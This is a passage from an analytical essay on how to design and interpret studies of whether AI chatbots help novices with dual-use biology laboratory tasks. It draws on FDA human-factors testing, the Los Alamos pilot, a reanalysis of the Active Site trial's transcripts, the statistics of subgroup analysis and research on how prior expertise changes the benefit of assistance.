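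That reasoning requires a trial large enough to rule out an important effect, and conditions that favour AI. Active Site's trial met neither requirement, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as an estimate of the worst case. A trial in a stocked laboratory also can't measure any help that AI might give in finding equipment. A real attacker may have more than eight weeks, accomplices, or tools released after the trial. A skilled-use estimate is therefore probably closer to the worst case than a typical-use estimate is, but it isn't an upper limit.

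Which estimate a developer needs most depends on whether it can restrict the model after release. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt the task after a model's release, with the success rates above. Typical use would produce 30 more successes than the internet alone. If all of them later learned to use the model as well as the trained group, that difference would rise to 180. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for that change and tighten its filters, but one that lets people download the model can't take it back, so it needs the skilled-use estimate before release.

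## Human factors validation of medical devices as a model for task testing

A success rate doesn't show why some participants failed. Makers of medical devices routinely study why users fail. Before they sell an infusion pump, for example, they watch nurses use it, record dangerous mistakes and look for the causes in the design. This is part of human factors engineering, also called usability engineering, which fits equipment to what people can and can't do.

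The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a process for this in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). FDA issued the current edition in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a consultancy, the revision updates definitions and moves the advice on reports to a companion document, but leaves the process largely unchanged. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes a similar process in its standard IEC 62366-1, whose current edition dates from 2020.

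### How device makers test for dangerous mistakes

A manufacturer first describes who will use the device, where, and with what training. It then divides the use of the device into tasks. FDA's example for a blood glucose meter has seven tasks, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the reading.

The maker next prepares a use-related risk analysis, a table that Fiala and Maiorana (2026) explain column by column in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*. For each task, the maker lists the possible error, the harm it could cause, how severe that harm would be, the safeguard against it, and the test that will show whether the safeguard works. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm. FDA puts severity ahead of probability because makers can rarely predict how often people will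 make an error, and many errors surprise them.

Device makers first test prototypes and fix what they can. In the final test, people who represent the intended users perform every critical task with the finished device, under realistic simulated conditions. Nurses and patients at home count as separate user groups. Participants get only the training real users would get, then wait at least an hour before the test, because people forget. Observers don't help them or ask them to think aloud, since either could change what they do.

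The observers record errors and close calls, in which a participant struggles or makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm. They then interview each participant about every problem the observers saw. Some participants don't notice their errors, and others make none but find something confusing.

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. The interviews trace the mistake to confusing options on the screen, and two people who avoided the mistake mention the same options. The maker redesigns the screen and tests it again. Counting errors alone would have revealed the danger, but the maker needed the interviews to learn what to change.

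Finally, the maker judges the remaining risk. The risk of a serious error is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical and the device's benefits outweigh it. In another example, several people skip disinfecting a finger before drawing blood, even though they have read the warning. FDA considers that risk acceptable because a redesign probably wouldn't change their habit.

### What 15 participants can reveal

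FDA recommends at least 15 participants per user group. If a problem affects a share p of users, and each participant runs into it independently, the chance that it appears at least once among n participants is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of users affected | Chance of seeing it among 15 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

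Fifteen people will therefore probably reveal a common problem but could easily miss a rare one. Even if none of them has a problem, the true rate could still be about 18%, the one-sided 95% upper bound (the value of p at which (1 − p)^15 = 0.05).

The custom also has some experimental support. FDA cites a 2003 study by Faulkner in which 60 people used one piece of software. Samples of 15 users revealed 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. Samples of five revealed 86% on average, but one revealed only 55%. These percentages presumably exclude problems that none of the 60 people encountered.

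FDA warns that the formula's assumptions don't hold in practice, because people differ in how likely they are to have trouble and one problem can lead to another. Recruitment matters too. If only people with poor eyesight misread a display, a maker that recruits none of them will miss the error, however many people it tests.

In an uplift study, success is the rare event to look for. If 15 novices with AI all fail, up to about 18% of similar novices might still succeed. A test of this size can therefore reveal how people fail, but it is far too small to establish that a model is safe.

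### Tracing failures in an uplift study

To adapt the method, experts would first list the steps an attacker must complete and mark which ones are essential to the attack. FDA allows device makers to rely on analysis alone for situations too dangerous to simulate, and misuse researchers would have to do the same for some steps. For the rest, they would watch novices attempt harmless stand-ins, record where each person stops, and find out why. How far the results apply to a real attack would depend on how closely the stand-ins match its demands.

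One advantage of uplift studies over device tests is that chatbot conversations leave a record of what each person asked and what the model answered, without anyone having to think aloud. Researchers can find bad advice in that record even if the participant never recognized it. They can also learn from close calls. If a participant makes a mistake, describes it to the model and recovers, researchers can see one way AI helps.

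Device tests usually have no control group, because the maker only wants to know whether people can use its product safely. An uplift study needs one, because watching people work with AI can show how they use its advice, but not how many would have completed the task without it.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that combined close observation with a small randomized comparison. The researchers recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience in laboratory biology. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. All ten attempted the same three-day task with harmless materials and got a second attempt if they failed. The final outcome was whether their sample contained a particular protein.

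| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day 2, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day 3, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least that large about 26% of the time. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the figures don't measure what either group could do without that help. The pilot is better evidence of where the difficulty lay, since five of the six people who failed their first attempt failed on day 2.

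The most informative observations came from early runs with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told volunteers to press a red button when the equipment had none. The o1 model seemed to solve this problem, but reading its long answers slowed volunteers down. A pass or fail result alone would not have revealed either problem.

Based on this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing whether uplift occurred. They think a formal test doesn't make sense because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure. They also say regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would count each type of mistake at every stage and give observations the same weight as success rates.

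They also recommend dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. Active Site's trial shows why this is useful. Its participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so the trial couldn't measure how those who failed would have done at virus production.

Their case against formal tests is weaker. Randomization and a larger sample can deal with differences between people. To decide whether to release a model, developers also need an estimate of how much AI changes the chance of success, which description can help explain but can't replace.

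Their rule of thumb for study size also has problems. They suggest dividing 1 by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failure, so a 1% probability would call for about 100 people with AI. But the chance of giving up differs from the chance of succeeding. Even if 1% of people would succeed, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

### The reanalysis of Active Site's transcripts

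After the Active Site trial ended, Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND, made the largest attempt so far to trace failures to their causes. Their analysis, published in November 2026, examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They began with a planning step in the molecular cloning task, in which participants chose materials from a list and decided how to combine them. The step required no manual skill, so a good model should have been able to help.

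Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones, but many had requested several options, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked the notebooks to see what each person used in their last attempt.

| AI group, molecular cloning | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
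| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a suitable method | Not counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who could have succeeded | 21% | 41% |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 failed. Under the original coding, 44 of them failed after choosing the right materials, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. In the reanalysis, 31 of the 48 had a plan that could not have worked, and only 17 had a workable one. The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice.

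The reanalysis doesn't change the trial's primary result, but it changes the explanation for it. For molecular cloning, at least, the models' mistakes seem to have provided a large part of the public's protection from novices with chatbots. Some people had read the result as evidence that the protection came from the need for practical skills, which text can't easily teach.

The 41% may be too high as an estimate of how many novices can do the practical work. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, people with bad plans might have failed in the laboratory even with good ones. Those who found a workable plan may also have been more capable. Because the new coding depends on the last attempt, someone who started with the right materials, failed through clumsiness and then switched to the wrong ones would count as a planning failure. The sample is also small, and 12 successes out of 29 are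 compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 59%.

These counts also cover only people with AI, so they show where that group failed but not whether the same people would have planned better or worse with the internet alone.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. If a newer model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. This rough estimate is probably too high, but it shows how much of the original result could depend on one planning step.

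### When mistakes protect the public

Device makers look for errors so they can remove them. In misuse testing, errors protect the public, because an attacker who makes enough of them fails. If many people get stuck at a step, a device maker has found a fault to fix, but a misuse researcher has found a barrier and needs to know how long it will last.

Device standards were written for users who don't intend harm. IEC's standard covers the risks of normal use, including mistakes. Makers can use it to identify the risks of abnormal use, such as sabotage, but not to assess or reduce them. Uplift studies can use the methods for observing people, but not the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

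Researchers could instead sort failures by whether a later model might remove them. Wrong advice is the least durable barrier, since developers are trying to make their models more accurate. Novices' trouble asking good questions may not last either, if models keep getting better at interpreting bad ones. Poor manual skill is probably more durable, but people can improve it through practice and videos. A lack of equipment may last longest, unless AI helps people obtain it.

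This sorting also affects which safeguards make sense. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. Such refusals would restore one barrier, but they would also obstruct students and scientists, and would achieve little if a video teaches the same thing.

Researchers should recheck the old barriers when a new model is released. Fiala and Maiorana explain when FDA expects a new test of a modified device. A maker doesn't need one if it improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut and users see and do the same things as before, but it does if it replaces an infusion pump's monochrome display with a touch screen. A new AI model behind the same chat window belongs with the second case, because FDA counts all the information a device gives its users as part of the interface, and a new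 model gives different answers.

The new test need not repeat everything. The FDA lets manufacturers test only the parts of device use that a change affects, and misuse researchers could likewise begin with the steps where wrong advice stopped people. The cheapest check is to give the new model the questions participants asked earlier and have experts grade its answers. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale, in which researchers would run a few large human studies, identify exactly where AI helps, and turn those points into benchmarks for later models.

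If the new model still gives the wrong advice, the barrier probably remains, at least for people who ask in the same way. If it gives the right advice, the researchers know only that one barrier is gone. Old transcripts can't show how far people would have got, because they would have asked different follow-up questions after a better answer. To find that out, researchers have to test novices in the laboratory again with the new model.

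## Subgroup claims in small trials

Developers want to know whom AI helps most, but a trial's average result can hide effect heterogeneity, meaning differences between people in how much an intervention changes their outcome. Researchers usually look for it by comparing subgroups, such as beginners and experienced people. ISIS-2, a heart attack trial from the 1980s, is a well-known example of how such comparisons can mislead.

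*Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reports a trial that randomized 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals to one of those four treatments. Within five weeks, 9.4% of patients on aspirin had died of vascular causes, such as heart disease or stroke, compared with 11.8% of those on placebo tablets. Aspirin cut the odds of death by 23%. But when the investigators divided patients by star sign, aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% among people born under Gemini or Libra and to lower them by 28% among everyone else.

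The published figures imply a p-value of about 0.003 for the difference between these two sets of patients, which would normally be strong evidence, but the investigators had twelve signs to choose from. Even if aspirin worked equally well for everyone, picking the two signs with the worst results would typically give a p-value of about 0.03.

Aspirin also appeared not to help people with diabetes or a previous heart attack, and those differences were about as large as the one for star signs. The ISIS-2 group found no other evidence for them, although they sound more plausible. Long-term trials had already shown that aspirin prevents deaths after a heart attack, so a doctor who believed the subgroup result would have withheld a useful drug.

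### Why interactions need larger samples

An interaction is the difference between the effects in two subgroups. Suppose a trial has N participants, half with AI and half without, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. Each half's average has a variance of σ²/(N/2), or 2σ²/N. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is the typical size of the chance error, is therefore:

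√(2σ²/N + 2σ²/N) = 2σ/√N

Now suppose that half the people in each group are beginners and half are experienced. To estimate the interaction, researchers calculate the effect of AI in each subgroup and subtract one from the other. This uses four averages, each from only N/4 people, so the standard error is:

√(4 × 4σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

The chance error in an estimated interaction is twice as large as in an estimated average effect. Because this error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, researchers need four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, they have to halve the error again, which takes sixteen times as many people as for the average effect.

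The statistician Andrew Gelman sets out this derivation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). He considers it reasonable to start by assuming that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. The table shows what different assumptions mean for an average effect of 20 points.

| Effect for beginners | Effect for experienced people | Interaction | Sample needed, compared with the average effect |
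|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | The same |

*Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) simulated trials and found that detecting an interaction less than a fifth the size of the overall effect takes at least 100 times the sample needed to detect the overall effect.

Few trials are large enough to reliably detect an interaction, meaning a difference in effect between subgroups. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004) reports that a trial with 80% power to detect its overall effect has only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size. Gelman calculates that power falls to 10% if the interaction is half as large. At that power, a statistically significant estimate of the interaction is on average more than three times its true size, because only unusually large estimates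 reach significance.

Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to pay particular attention to statistical power when they study how effects vary. That could be very expensive for an uplift study. A trial sixteen times the size of Active Site's would need about 2,400 people, and Active Site's trial was already too small to estimate its average effect reliably.

### Testing several subgroups

If researchers run k independent tests at the 5% level and no real interaction exists, the chance of at least one false positive is:

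1 − 0.95^k

If there are no real interactions, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold is 23% for five independent tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests keeps that chance near 5%, but it makes real interactions even harder to detect. The research methods blog Data Colada suggests that many published interactions were found only after researchers got a disappointing result and split their participants in a new way.

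Burke and colleagues (2015) compare a subgroup analysis to a diagnostic test, which a doctor can't interpret without some idea of how likely the disease was beforehand. Suppose researchers test 1,000 characteristics across many trials, and only 100 of those characteristics change the effect of AI. With 10% power, the tests detect 10 of the 100 and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so only 10 of the 55 significant results, or 18%, are real. With 80% power, 64% of the significant results would be real.

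### Significant in one subgroup but not in the other

Many researchers skip the interaction test and instead test the effect separately in each subgroup. If it is significant in only one, they conclude that the effect differs between them. This is a mistake, because two nearly identical effects can have p-values on either side of 0.05. A trial with 80% power overall has about 51% power in each half of its participants. Even if the effect is the same in both halves, there is a 50% chance that it will be significant in only one.

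Brookes and colleagues simulated trials in which the treatment effect did not differ between subgroups. Testing each subgroup separately falsely suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of cases, depending on whether the treatment worked overall. The interaction test did so in 5%, the expected rate.

This mistake would be easy to make with Active Site's trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants a test of nonverbal reasoning and compared their scores with their success at cell culture. Each extra standard deviation on the test multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 among people with only the internet (p = 0.020) and by 1.84 among people with AI (p = 0.075). Someone who looked only at the p-values might conclude that reasoning ability stops mattering once people have AI, and so that AI makes up for weak reasoning.

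But 1.95 and 1.84 are almost the same. The relevant comparison is their ratio, 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 2.27, p = 0.90). Equivalently, each extra standard deviation of reasoning ability multiplies the odds ratio for AI access by an estimated 0.94, which is hardly any change.

### The ICEMAN criteria

ICEMAN is a checklist for judging claims that a treatment works better for some people than others. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues built it from 36 criteria in earlier publications and tried it out on 17 users (*Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, 2020). It has five main questions for a single trial. The table applies them informally to the star signs and to Active Site's tests.

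| Question | Star signs in ISIS-2 | Active Site's subgroup tests |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | No | The paper reports no predictions |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | No | Theories of expertise point in both directions |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | Yes, with p at about 0.003 | No, with p between 0.12 and 0.90 |
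| Did they test few characteristics, or allow for the number? | No | Yes, they tested four |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs on a continuous scale? | Not applicable | Yes, they used the full scale |

The first two questions guard against explanations that researchers invent after seeing the data. The last matters because a researcher who divides people into "high" and "low" scorers can choose the dividing line that gives the most striking result. Dividing people this way also discards information and reduces power, according to *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*.

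Users finish by rating the claim's credibility in one of four bands, from very low (less than a 25% chance that the difference is real) to high (more than 75%). The p-value counts no more than the other answers. The star signs would therefore get a very low rating despite their low p-value, while a well-predicted difference with a borderline p-value could still be fairly credible. Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are arbitrary and that there may never be enough data to check the ratings, because researchers so rarely try to replicate subgroup findings.

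ICEMAN may not apply to characteristics that researchers measure after randomization, because the treatment could have changed them. Two of Active Site's four characteristics have this problem. Participants searched YouTube while they worked, and having AI probably affected how many searches they made. Only 127 people took the reasoning test, which came at the end of the study. AI is unlikely to have changed their scores, but it may have affected who stayed to take the test.

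### What Active Site's tests can rule out

The table gives all four results. Each ratio is the factor by which AI's odds ratio for success at cell culture changes when the characteristic is one standard deviation higher.

| Characteristic | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Experience with AI models | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
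| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 | 0.27 to 1.65 | 0.38 |

Hong and colleagues accurately conclude that they identified no subgroup with a substantially different effect, but this doesn't mean that AI helped everyone equally. If AI's overall odds ratio for cell culture were exactly 1.8, as the raw success rates suggest, the interval for reasoning would allow an odds ratio from 0.7 to 4.1 for someone one standard deviation above average in reasoning, so AI could have hindered such people or helped them a great deal.

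Even with two equal subgroups, the trial would have had 80% power only for an interaction of about 43 percentage points, such as AI raising success by 35 points in one half and lowering it by 8 points in the other. The tests also covered only cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

Schandelmaier and colleagues designed ICEMAN only for claims that a subgroup difference exists, so it can't turn a weak test into evidence that there is no difference. Researchers can easily misuse it this way. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria*, a review of bed nets, applies ICEMAN to a comparison of rural and mixed settings and concludes that there is very likely no difference. It then notes that the tool isn't meant to rule out a difference. An equivalence test would be needed for that.

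Whether AI helps one group more than another also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10% and able people's from 40% to 60%. The odds ratios are about the same (2.1 and 2.25), so a test like Active Site's would find almost no interaction. But AI adds 5 successes per hundred novices and 20 per hundred able people. A developer worried about the number of successful attackers needs to compare these absolute increases.

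Hong and colleagues also report that, within the AI group, heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture. They argue that this counts against a simple relationship between the amount of use and the benefit. This evidence is weak because nobody randomized how much people used AI, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. The interval is also wide, ranging from odds of success 29% lower to odds 2.73 times as high for each extra standard deviation of use.

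### Partial pooling

Researchers don't have to choose between trusting each subgroup's own result and assuming that everyone responds alike. Partial pooling is a compromise in which a hierarchical model treats the subgroups' true effects as varying around a common average. It moves each estimate towards that average, and it moves the noisiest estimates furthest. The weight on a subgroup's own result is:

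w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across subgroups, and s is the standard error of the subgroup's own estimate. The remaining weight, 1 − w, goes to the average.

Suppose a trial estimates the effect of AI in three subgroups. The true effects vary between subgroups with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the average of the estimates, weighted by precision, is 10 points.

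| Subgroup | Own estimate | Standard error | Weight on own estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biology courses | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Some biology courses | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Biology degree | 40 | 15 | 0.1 | 13 |

The graduates' estimate falls from 40 points to 13 because it comes from few people and is very uncertain. The size of the drop depends heavily on τ, the standard deviation of the true effects. If τ were 15 points instead of 5, the graduates' pooled estimate would be about 27. A trial with three subgroups provides little information about τ, so the pooled estimate can depend largely on the researchers' prior assumptions.

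The ISIS-2 group also recommended giving more weight to the overall result than to the subgroup's own data when there is little sign that the effect really differs between subgroups. For star signs, τ is presumably zero, so all the weight goes to the average and the best estimate for a Gemini is the same as for everyone else.

Hong and colleagues used partial pooling across tasks, not across kinds of people. After the trial, they fitted a model to all five tasks that let AI's effect vary between tasks around a common average. The model also gave each participant a skill level, since someone who is good at one task is likely to be good at others. It raised the estimated risk ratio for completing all three core tasks from 0.79 to 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped.

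The higher figure is plausible because the statistical model uses far more data, but it assumes that the tasks are similar enough to inform each other. Hong and colleagues compared several statistical models by how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. Including participants' skill improved the predictions a lot, while pooling the tasks improved them only slightly. Hong and colleagues also saw in participants' transcripts that the AI models often gave wrong advice on molecular cloning. If AI really was less useful for that task, pooling would overstate its benefit there. This matters for misuse because someone who has to complete every step can fail at a single one, even if AI helps with the typical step.

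### Highly able users

The people misuse researchers worry about most may be unusually capable, and a small trial contains few of them. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes 1/(f(1 − f)) times the sample needed to detect the average effect, where f is the subgroup's share of participants. This gives the factor of four for two equal halves, 11 for a subgroup of 10%, and 51 for a subgroup of 2%.

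Even the effect within such a subgroup is very uncertain. If 15 of Active Site's 153 participants had been highly able, and about half of them had succeeded at cell culture, the estimated effect of AI on them would have been uncertain by about 50 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 15 points for the whole trial.

Treating ability as a continuous scale uses everyone's data, but the estimate is still least certain at the extremes. If reasoning scores followed a bell curve, only about three of the 127 people tested would have scored more than two standard deviations above the trial's average. At that level, the range for AI's odds ratio widens to between 0.3 and 9, again taking the overall odds ratio of 1.8 as exact. This range also assumes that the relationship continues in a straight line where there are almost no data.

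Partial pooling can make this problem look smaller than it is. In the example above, it reduced the estimate for the most qualified people from 40 points to 13. That is sensible when most outlying results are noise, and it would have protected patients from the star sign result. But if the most qualified people really gain far more from AI, the pooled estimate could lead a developer to underestimate the danger. Researchers should report the subgroup's own estimate and its full range alongside the pooled estimate, and show how the pooled estimate changes under different assumptions about τ.

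A better solution is to recruit more people of high ability. A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know how much AI helps these people, but may not need to prove that it helps them more than it helps others. A separate trial with 153 able participants could estimate AI's effect on them about as precisely as Active Site estimated its effect on novices. The trial's designers would have to choose in advance which ability to select for, because skill in biology, skill with AI and general reasoning could each change the effect differently. They would still learn little about the one person in a thousand who is exceptionally good at all three.

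## How prior expertise changes the effect of assistance

Researchers who study AI misuse mostly recruit novices, so they need to know whether AI would help trained people more or less than novices. Education researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1950s. They call it an aptitude-treatment interaction when a treatment's effect depends on a characteristic they measured beforehand, such as prior knowledge.

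The psychologist Lee Cronbach (1957) called for this research in an address, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. He complained that experimenters compared treatments and dismissed differences between people as noise, while other psychologists studied the differences and ignored treatments. He wanted the two groups to find out together which treatment suits which person.

### A regression line for each treatment

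Researchers measure each person's aptitude, X, before the trial. They then fit a separate straight line to the scores, Y, in each group:

Without AI: Y = a₀ + b₀X

With AI: Y = a₁ + b₁X

The effect of AI on someone with aptitude X is the vertical distance between the lines, (a₁ − a₀) + (b₁ − b₀)X. If the slopes are equal, AI has the same effect on everyone. Otherwise the lines cross where X = (a₀ − a₁)/(b₁ − b₀).

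Suppose a person's test score is 20 + 6X without AI and 44 + 3X with it, where X is prior knowledge on a scale from 0 to 10. AI then raises a complete beginner's score from 20 to 44 but lowers an expert's from 80 to 74. The two lines cross at X = 8, so a school should give the tool only to students below that level. If the slope with AI were 4 instead of 3, the lines would cross at 12, which is off the scale, and everyone would gain. A trial that recruited only people between 0 and 3 would show a clear benefit in both cases, and might not be precise enough to distinguish the two cases.

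### Why Cronbach came to doubt these interactions

Cronbach and his colleague Richard Snow spent years collecting studies of such interactions. By 1975 Cronbach doubted that the findings would yield general laws, because an interaction found in one study often failed to appear in the next. He suspected that each interaction depended on others that nobody had measured. Structured teaching might suit anxious students, for example, but only with some teachers or in some subjects. He compared the search to a hall of mirrors. Each further characteristic also quadruples the sample needed to detect an interaction of a given size.

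Later evidence supports his doubts. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies of the correlation between prior knowledge and how much people then learn. The average was close to zero (−0.06), but the correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.69 to 0.62.

Cronbach also warned that findings about people go out of date, sometimes before researchers have gathered enough of them to build a theory. This is a serious problem for uplift studies because an interaction measured with one AI model may disappear with the next.

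### The expertise reversal effect

Guidance that helps novices learn can be useless or harmful to people who already know the subject. Psychologists call this interaction the expertise reversal effect, and it has held up fairly well.

The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A novice solving an equation without help uses up that capacity searching for the next step, and a worked example removes the need to search. An expert already knows the steps. According to Kalyuga's *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2009), the extra guidance then takes up working memory that the expert could have used for learning.

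Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants in a 2025 meta-analysis, which Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarizes for teachers. With more support, people with little prior knowledge learned more, by 0.505 standard deviations, while people with a lot of prior knowledge learned less, by 0.428 standard deviations. More support would therefore move a typical novice to about the 69th percentile of novices with less support, and a typical expert to about the 33rd percentile of experts with less support. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

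These studies measured learning from support that a teacher or researcher had chosen. A chatbot's user can ask for less detail or ignore the answer, so an expert doesn't have to read an explanation meant for beginners. The effect is a reason to expect AI to help experts less than novices, but only a weak reason to expect AI to harm experts.

### Customer support workers

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 technical support workers, most of them in the Philippines. The workers' firm introduced a tool built on GPT-3, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool suggested replies to customers, which workers could edit or ignore.

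The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers. The most skilled workers' productivity changed little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience did as well with the tool as workers with more than six months' experience did without it. Some of the gain persisted during software outages, so workers had apparently learned from the tool's suggestions.

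Managers decided who got the tool first, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to compare changes over time between workers with and without it. A small randomized pilot gave similar results, but the researchers had no record of which workers were in its control group.

The tool's training probably explains much of the pattern. The developer gave extra weight to conversations by top performers, so the tool passed on what the best workers already knew. A general chatbot also draws on knowledge from outside the user's workplace, so it might have more to offer an expert.

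*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast, from a randomized trial of 5,940 support workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. All had less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half had a tool that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each conversation. Access raised customers' ratings by an average of only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But the estimated effect was a gain of 0.81 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest earlier ratings and a loss of 0.28 for the fifth with the highest.

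The gain for the weakest fifth looks too large. They used the suggestions in only 39% of conversations, which implies that using them every time would raise ratings by 2.1 points, yet their customers came back with the same problem about as often as before. Part of the pattern may be regression to the mean. Workers with the lowest ratings one month have usually had some bad luck, so their ratings tend to rise the next month anyway, while the highest ratings tend to fall. Comparing each fifth with control workers from the same fifth would remove this bias, but the paper's main model doesn't include a separate time trend for each fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparison by length of service is safer in this respect, since luck doesn't affect how long someone has had a job.

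Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted the routines of the best workers, who handled several conversations at once. The tool seemed to increase the time they spent away from each customer. They used its suggestions in only 18% of conversations, which is evidence against overreliance.

Who gained most also depended on the outcome measured. Access cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 6.6% for the weakest fifth, 11.5% for the middle fifth and 4% for the strongest fifth. A straight line can't describe a benefit that peaks in the middle, so researchers should also test for a curved relationship between skill and benefit.

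### Studies in which skilled people gained more

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. They found no clear average effect. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed and how they carried it out.

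*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compares programmers in Italy, which temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023, with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In the days after the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy wrote more and better code relative to the others, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. This suggests that ChatGPT had been hindering less experienced programmers and helping experienced ones. But the results cover only a few days, and nobody knows how many programmers got around the ban.

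Skill with AI can matter separately from knowledge of the subject. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) treats it as a separate ability that includes stating a goal clearly and interpreting uncertain answers. In that study, training and structured guidance reduced the differences between users without lowering average performance. An uplift study should therefore measure both AI skill and subject knowledge before the trial begins.

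### Novices and experts on biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on on-screen biology problems from eight sets of tests, with either the internet alone or the internet and several mid-2025 models. The 4.16-fold gain it found is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase.

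Much of the evidence comes from ten people, mostly without a science background, who alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task in one condition.

Zhang and colleagues compared the novices with experts on four of the tests, and the novices with AI scored higher than the experts on three. On virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%. On molecular biology, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%.

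The comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30. More importantly, no expert had AI. The study therefore shows that novices with AI can compete with unaided experts on written questions, but it can't show how much AI would help those experts compared with the novices.

The models alone scored 49% on molecular biology, nearly twice as high as the novices who used them. Many novices would apparently have done better by accepting the models' answers more often. These tests are therefore a poor guide to tasks where users must rely on their own judgment to correct a model.

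### Why gains differ between novices and experts

These results have at least three possible explanations, and a trial can be designed to distinguish them:

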